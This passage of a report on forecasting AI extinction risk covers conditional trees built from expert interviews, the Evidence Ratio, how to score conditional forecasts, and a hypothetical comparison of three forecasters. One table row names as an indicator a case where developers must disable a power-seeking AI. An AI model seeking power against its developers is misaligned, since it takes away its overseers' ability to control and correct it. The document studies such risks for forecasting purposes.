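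McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used a similar idea in *Conditional Trees* to find indicators of AI risk. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each to name events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change their estimate of the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A conditional tree arranges such events in sequence, and each branch shows how the forecast would change as forecasters learn whether each event happened.

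The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event and how it would change their view of the final risk. For comparison, the researchers took the AI questions with the most forecasters on two public platforms. The table shows the five most informative questions from each source, with each question's value given as a percentage of the highest possible value.

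| From interviews | Value | From platforms | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | Success at aligning highly advanced AI | 0.28% |
| AI deprives many people of basic freedoms | 3.55% | AI passes a demanding Turing test | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Emulation of a brain | 0.23% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | 1.59% | AI matches human intelligence | 0.14% |
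| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Each question has detailed criteria. For example, the question about basic freedoms resolves to yes if AI systems prevent at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030. Freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year would also count.

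Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (*p* = 0.025). The ratio was 11 for questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, but that difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the platforms, whose users choose questions that interest them for their own sake.

Eight people estimated that even the best question captures only about 6% of the value of knowing the final answer. A question counts as "informative" here if its answer would change the forecasters' minds, even if it doesn't help predict what will happen. If the forecasters misunderstand how AI could cause extinction, they may choose the wrong indicators.

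The choice of indicators can therefore favor one side. Superforecasters in this study put more weight on concrete harm from AI, while experts also valued questions about whether developers can align AI systems with human intentions. The Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern in its earlier project with people who disagreed about AI risk. The skeptics rarely found theoretical arguments persuasive but said demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their estimates. An evaluator should include indicators from both sides so that the questions don't test only one side's account of how the danger would develop.

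Conditional trees are also expensive. McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews, one or two questions per person, and help from language models. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes another way to compare possible indicators, the Evidence Ratio. This is the difference between a group's average forecast if the indicator occurs and if it doesn't, divided by the average spread of individual forecasts in the two cases. In the report's example, forecasters put the chance of annual world economic growth above 15% by 2045 at 45% if AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030, and at 10% if it doesn't. If individual forecasts had a standard deviation of ten points in each case, the ratio would be 3.5. If the indicator were instead the Red Sox winning the World Series, the ratio would be about zero.

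The Evidence Ratio rises with agreement, so a group that shares a mistaken theory can give a bad indicator a high ratio. A good indicator may also quickly become less useful. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, the best AI systems often completed software tasks that take people 12 to 24 hours. A question about whether AI will be good at coding by 2030 now does little to distinguish between forecasters.

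### What an indicator can reveal about the final forecast

When an indicator resolves, we can score forecasts of the indicator itself, but not the conditional forecasts that connect it to the final event. Suppose two people both give a 10% chance that AI will cause a serious accident by 2030. One puts the risk of a later catastrophe at 30% after an accident and 2% without one. The other puts it at 2% and 1%. Both will receive the same Brier score in 2030 whether or not an accident happens. But if one does, their estimates of the risk of catastrophe will differ by a factor of 15.

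The indicator can still be used to test whether forecasters change their views as they said they would. If the accident happens, the person who said 30% should move close to 30%, unless other news has arrived. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this as their questions begin to resolve in 2030. If forecasters don't update as they said, that would suggest their conditional forecasts were careless or insincere. Forecasters who pass may still be wrong about the risk.

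Conditional forecasts are also easy to mistake for estimates of cause and effect. *Improving judgments of existential risk* gives the example of a steep carbon tax that looks useless because governments adopt it only after Florida is under water. A forecaster could likewise reasonably rate a catastrophe as more likely if governments impose strict controls on AI than if they don't. That forecast wouldn't mean the controls are dangerous, because a frightening accident would make both the controls and a catastrophe more likely.

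Anyone can now forecast some of these indicators on Metaculus, which hosts a series based on the study. The series includes the extinction question, four of the most informative indicators, and four pairs of conditional questions. It is due to end in July 2100, and the extinction forecasts will remain unscored for as long as it runs, but forecasts on the indicators will be scored much sooner.

### Reporting each measure separately

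The table shows hypothetical results for three forecasters who answered the same questions. Gain is how much better a forecaster scored than the opening consensus, using the consensus a year later in place of the outcome.

| Measure | Consensus follower | Coherent dissenter | Erratic expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 | 2% | 15% | 5% to 30%, depending on the month |
| Squared distance from consensus (lower is better) | 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
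| Gain after one year (higher is better) | 0.000 | +0.004 | −0.010 |
| Conditional checks failed | 12% | 8% | 55% |
| Excess movement per question | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Brier score on 80 resolved AI questions | 0.170 | 0.165 | 0.210 |

If these results were combined into one ranking, the winner would depend on how the evaluator weighted the measures. If the evaluator ranks the three people on each of the five measures below the first row and averages the ranks, the follower and the dissenter tie at 1.6. Counting distance from consensus twice puts the follower ahead, and counting the Brier score twice puts the dissenter ahead. No long-range data exist that could show which weights are right.

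The consensus follower is careful and reasonably accurate, but a program that copied the consensus would get nearly the same results. The evaluator can use its forecasts as a summary of what informed people think, but shouldn't count them as independent support for the 2% estimate.

The coherent dissenter is far from the consensus, but carelessness is an unlikely explanation. This person rarely contradicts themselves and is at least as accurate as the follower on resolved questions, although with 80 questions a lead of 0.005 could easily be luck. The consensus also moved about 55% of the way toward the dissenter's forecasts within a year, but on long-range questions that may only mean the dissenter's opinion became more popular. The evaluator has good reason to keep this person in the group and read their arguments, but no evidence that 15% is closer to the truth than 2%.

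The erratic expert's probabilities are unreliable. They failed 55% of the conditional checks, so many of them contradict each other, and the worse Brier score suggests that they are also less accurate. But the expert may still know something useful, despite the negative gain. The gain and the distance from consensus together imply that the consensus moved about a third of the way toward the expert's forecasts, so the expert may have noticed something real and overreacted to it. An evaluator could leave the expert's numbers out of an average and still ask for the reasoning behind them.

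The evaluator should publish both the 2% and the 15% forecasts, because neither is well enough supported to replace the other. The most useful next step would be to ask the follower and the dissenter for an indicator that resolves by 2030 and on which their forecasts differ widely, and to record now how each would respond to the result.
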